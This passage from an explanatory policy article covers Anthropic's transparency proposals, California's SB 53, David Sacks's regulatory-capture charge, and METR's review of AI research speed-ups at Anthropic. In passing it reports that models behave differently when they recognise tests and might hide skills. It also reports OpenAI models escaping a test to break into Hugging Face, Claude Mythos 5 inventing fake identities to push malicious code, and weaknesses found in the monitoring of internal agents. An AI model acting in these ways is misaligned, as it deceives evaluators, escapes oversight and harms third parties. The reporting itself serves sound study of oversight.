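In October 2025, however, Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. The scenarios grew out of the blackmail experiment that Clark had described to the House committee four months earlier.

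System cards, the reports developers publish about new models, describe the same problem in 2026. Apollo Research did not believe it could learn much about Claude Opus 4.6's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30% more than Opus 4.6 did, though Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected it was being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that it could largely distinguish tests from real use internally. The effect on its behaviour had so far been modest.

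Test recognition undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because a model that cannot find software flaws cannot pretend to find them, although an able model could hide its skill. It also makes data from real use more valuable. Longterm Wiki notes that OpenAI found "far lower" rates of test recognition when it evaluated models on production data. Only the company has that data, so test recognition weakens the case for relying on outside tests before release and strengthens Clark's demand for information from inside companies.

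### Sacks's accusation and the replies

On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House AI adviser, responded to Clark's post on X. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" built on fear. Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark had warned the UN about regulatory capture in 2023.

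The two sides had been arguing about state AI laws for months. Earlier in 2025 the administration had backed a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Amodei opposed it as "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. In September, California's governor signed SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back it. Sacks argued that state laws would create a "patchwork" that slowed American companies in a race with China.

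Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and would prefer a single federal standard, but had supported SB 53 because Congress was slow. He compared transparency to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups would help avoid a restrictive reaction like the one nuclear power met.

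Amodei (2025) replied for the company on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He did not name Sacks or Clark's essay, or address Clark's argument for fear. He listed areas of agreement with the administration, including a $200 million defence contract, and said Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal alternative. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic customers, so harming them would make no sense.

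On the narrow question of state laws, then, everyone claimed to dislike a patchwork. They disagreed about whether states should wait for Congress.

Outside the administration, the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, xAI, endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* harshly criticized both sides. It called Clark's essay "self-serving sci-fi speculation" and noted that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that talk of danger makes AI companies seem more valuable. But it found this criticism less compelling from Sacks and Musk, who had influenced policy by working directly for the president.

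### Does the capture charge fit the facts?

Anthropic had published its own proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025), that July. The law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*) has much in common with the proposal.

| | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of the most capable models; example cut-offs of $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million |
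| Safety plan | Publish it and certify compliance | Publish it and comply with it |
| At each release | Summary of tests, results and safeguards | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Reports to government | None among its main points | Serious incidents within 15 days; regular confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| False statements | Illegal to lie about compliance | Illegal to mislead about compliance or catastrophic risk |
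| Maximum fine | None stated | $1 million per violation |

If Anthropic wanted to burden startups, this was a poor way to do it. A company under $500 million in revenue escapes the main duties, and very few small companies can afford 10^26 operations. Amodei said the law exempts every company below the revenue line, which is slightly too strong. A smaller developer that trains such a large model must still publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, though the fines apply only to large developers. Anthropic's own example cut-off of $100 million would have covered more companies than California's. (Sacks raised the startup complaint again in October 2026, about a bill that he said Anthropic had written, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported.)

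Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's part in creating the law. A California Legislature analysis names three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, and Anthropic is not among them. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributes the transparency duties to recommendations from the governor's expert working group. Anthropic did have some influence, since Amodei says it proposed an early version of the revenue exemption.

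The main burden falls on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but it is small. Anthropic compared the safety plan to its existing Responsible Scaling Policy and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies. Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $7 billion, so the maximum fine would equal about 75 minutes of revenue.

Anthropic could still benefit from its proposal, which would legally require disclosures that companies now make voluntarily, so that no competitor could gain an advantage by dropping them. The company also gets a reputation for responsibility, and a light law may prevent a stricter one. Critics who wanted tougher rules therefore have a better case for alleging regulatory capture than Sacks did. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the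 tech industry, although that charge is not specific to Anthropic.

The compute threshold may help Anthropic too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that total includes the later stages of training, which the law also counts. Those models would therefore need no transparency report under SB 53. A commenter there thinks Anthropic's largest models probably exceed the threshold, which would keep the company itself under the law, and Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. But outsiders cannot easily check whether a model exceeds the threshold. The law requires California's technology department to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders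 can verify who is covered.

SB 53 also falls well short of what Clark had demanded in Berkeley. It covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident of certain kinds. It does not require companies to release data on jobs, mental health or child safety, and neither would Anthropic's proposal. The reports on internal use go beyond what a customer can see, but the companies write these summaries themselves, and the law gives California no power to test a model.

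New York and Illinois had passed comparable laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. By then, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

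## 2026: disclosure from inside the laboratories and calls for binding rules

In 2026 Clark took charge of the Anthropic Institute, which publishes information from inside the laboratory voluntarily rather than because a law like SB 53 requires it. Anthropic launched the institute on 11 March and said it would draw on research from across the company to inform other researchers and the public (Anthropic, 2026). The institute's agenda, published in May, covers the economy, threats and resilience, AI systems in everyday use, and the use of AI to develop AI (Anthropic, 2026).

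When Anthropic briefed government on its Mythos model in April, Clark said that government "has to know about this stuff". According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by the Institute in June, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems. Under the 2021 proposal, officials would have learned about such a model only when ordinary customers could.

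*When AI builds itself* also updates a test much like the one Clark had described to Congress a year earlier, in which a model rewrites code to speed up the training of a small AI model. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026, while Claude Opus 4 had made it about 3 times as fast the year before. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude remained much weaker than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

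### Measuring how much AI research AI does

On 17 September Anthropic proposed three measurements that every frontier laboratory could publish. Days earlier, Amodei had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Two members of the Institute wrote the proposal and Clark set the direction of the research, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the company wanted the public to know as much as possible of what the laboratories know.

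The first measurement is the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken over each kind of task. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 AI collaborates, and at AL4 it leads, doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

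Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did none of this work fully autonomously.

Since one Claude model graded the work of others, an outsider would want people or another company's model to check the grades. The steps in the scale can also exaggerate change. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so more than 64% was one step short of "leads". A slightly better model could raise much of that work to "leads", and the index would rise sharply although daily practice had changed little.

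Nor does the share of work that AI leads reveal how much faster the company is moving. Other figures address speed, and they differ widely:

| What is compared | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their output with Mythos Preview, against no AI (median of 130 people, March 2026) | about 4 times |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, against its earlier rate | 1.9 times |
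| The same comparison with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic supplied the top two figures. It considers the code figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. It expects that staff overestimated their output in the other. The lower two figures, from the outside evaluator METR, are closer to what a government would want to know, since an engineer can write far more code without the next model arriving any sooner.

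### Measuring oversight and compute

The second measurement concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. About 30,000 of them were working at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform in August. Anthropic measures how many of their actions pass through a monitor, how quickly it reviews suspicious ones, and how many it blocks or escalates.

It reported 100% coverage. One system checks actions before the agents take them. In August it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks, and the 50 or so most urgent go to a person.

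A monitor with full coverage checks every action but may not recognise every bad one. A low blocking rate could therefore mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was poor. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how often the monitor catches misbehaviour planted by testers, and an independent team would need to try to get past it. METR and Redwood Research ran a three-week exercise of this kind inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in its monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems.

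The third measurement is how a company divides its compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and 12% of the compute used for AI-led research. That week may have been unusual, and the result depends on what the company classes as safety research. Anthropic also notes that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute is not the same as its share of effort. The figure would be more useful if several companies published it for years under the same definitions.

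Anthropic says it included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An outsider could rerun the company's classification on a random sample of jobs. That autumn, METR began to examine how Anthropic divides its compute but did not get to finish.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, was already working there before Anthropic published the promise. METR staff, with a combined workload of about two and a half full-time people, were inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building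 AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

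These estimates are about benchmark scores, and many of the scores were close to the maximum. METR also found that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped the planned check on how it split compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access in future by criticising a company's redactions.

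METR's access revealed information that no outside reader could have found. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the company had passed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

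The public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it presented an uncertain judgement as a firm one where certainty mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also criticised the February report, judging in May that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave readers little information about the risk.

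In Berkeley, Clark had asked the public to force companies to share what they know. METR's work is evidence that the numbers companies publish are much more useful when someone outside the company has also read the unpublished ones.

### Compute as a weaker warning

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track compute because it would show who was about to have a powerful system. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which makes this approach harder. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far fewer and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. An official relying on such estimates would have looked for larger training runs than the ones that produced these models.

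METR's finding about the acceleration is consistent with this. If models improve faster while training compute does not grow faster, developers must be getting more out of each operation. The amount of compute that once marked a frontier model then becomes a weaker indicator of what a new model can do, and increasingly capable models fall below a threshold fixed in law.

International agreements face a similar difficulty. backslashN points out that some proposals rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. As the compute needed to train such a model falls, smaller clusters start to matter, and there are many more of them. Large clusters remain worth watching because the largest models may still need them. Inspectors can still count chips, but they are less able to infer from them what a company has built.

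Kaplan's article discusses an alternative, pretraining loss. This is a model's error in predicting text, measured after the first stage of training, and it is the error that scaling laws describe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls when a developer improves its methods or data, as well as when it adds compute, so it captures gains that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

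Outsiders also cannot see loss. Anthropic's published curve starts with its first Claude model in 2023 and ends with three models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released. The November model was considerably more capable than Fable 5.2, the strongest model available to customers. A government that measured only the models on the market would not have known the November model existed.

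### From transparency to obligation

Anthropic's policy changed along with its disclosures. Amodei conceded that transparency rules were not enough, and the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June starts from the same view. Under it, large developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. They would also publish a safety framework, a system card for each major release and a risk report at least every six months, and report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

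The larger change from the company's 2025 proposal is outside review. Each developer would regularly engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. METR's review of the August report was close to a trial run of this system, except that Anthropic chose the evaluator.

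Under the framework, redactions should still let a reader of the public report judge the level of risk about the same as someone with all the company's information would. Anthropic's August report arguably failed this test on the speed of research, because a sentence in the public version ruled out a possibility that the private version left open.

Anthropic also proposed that government have some way to "block or deter" dangerous models, and it offered several options. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first. Fines would scale with global revenue, whereas SB 53 sets a fixed maximum.

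One suggested safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, which is hard to reconcile with Clark's original argument. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant risk by the developer or the evaluator. A government laboratory could then discover a dangerous ability and still have to wait for someone else to report it. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark feared this sort of gap between measurement and decisions. However, Anthropic says that a government agency would ideally perform the evaluations and might eventually replace the private evaluators. That would close the gap if the agency's findings then counted as grounds for action.

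The same month, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted by The Decoder. Clark himself called for regulation and the ability to slow AI in June, September and October. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

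Clark's position had shifted since 2024, when he had doubts about a worldwide halt. An option to slow down is less drastic than a halt, but it still gives somebody the kind of lasting power he had been wary of. The case for accepting that power is stronger if AI research is accelerating, because there is less time between noticing a danger and having to act.

### What governments can do now

Governments have some capacity to test AI in 2026, but it is uneven. In the United States, CAISI has a task force and testing agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute runs demanding tests. In one, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to press the real maintainer of a software project on GitHub to approve malicious code. A questionnaire about dangerous knowledge would not have revealed this behaviour. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence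 of real-world harm. The case supports the argument for skilled government testers and shows that tests of capable agents must themselves be contained.

In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend two models. The government could therefore already halt a company's products in some circumstances, whether or not it had the measurements to judge when to do so. Under Anthropic's framework, such an order would follow from defined violations and could be challenged in court.

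None of this lets a government regularly see the three things Anthropic measured in September. METR is a private nonprofit that was there with the company's permission. CAISI or the British institute could do the same work, but they would need people who can judge internal training data as well as people who can test a finished model.

### Whose measures, and whose advantage?

Anthropic chose the measures by which it will be judged, and it could favour those that make it look good. But the 6% figure for safety research is not obviously flattering, nor is the finding that AI leads a quarter of the company's research. Anthropic also published its methods so that others could apply or criticise them. Its control over the checking is a stronger reason for concern, since it could redact METR's evidence and drop part of its inquiry. This would matter less if evaluators had a legal right to the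 information. The June framework would give them some such rights, though developers could still keep trade secrets out of public view.

All three measurements are about how companies build AI. In 2025 Clark had urged workers worried about jobs and parents worried about chatbots to demand data, but these measurements would not address their concerns. The Institute's research agenda covers the economy, but it creates no duty to publish.

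A leaked Anthropic draft bill raised a different suspicion, because it would have overridden much state law. In its June framework, the company says Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures, and only on the specific matters that regime covers. By that principle, a federal law that replaces state rules on catastrophic risk can be an improvement, but a weaker one would remove protections that states had already enacted, with the company's help. The principle also protects state laws on other subjects, so a broad override would violate it even if the federal safety rules were strict.

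The proposals have also been criticised as favouring large firms, a charge Sacks had made in another form in 2025. The June framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Startups below those thresholds would be exempt. Established companies can absorb the cost of evaluators more easily than a newcomer that has just crossed the thresholds, but a newcomer of that size would not be small.

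The test's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, which suits conditions where good models need less training. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as training costs fall. Without one, a small company with a very efficient method could build a dangerous model and escape the rules. The exemption that answers Sacks would then be the framework's biggest gap, and a government would need its own tests to notice such a model.
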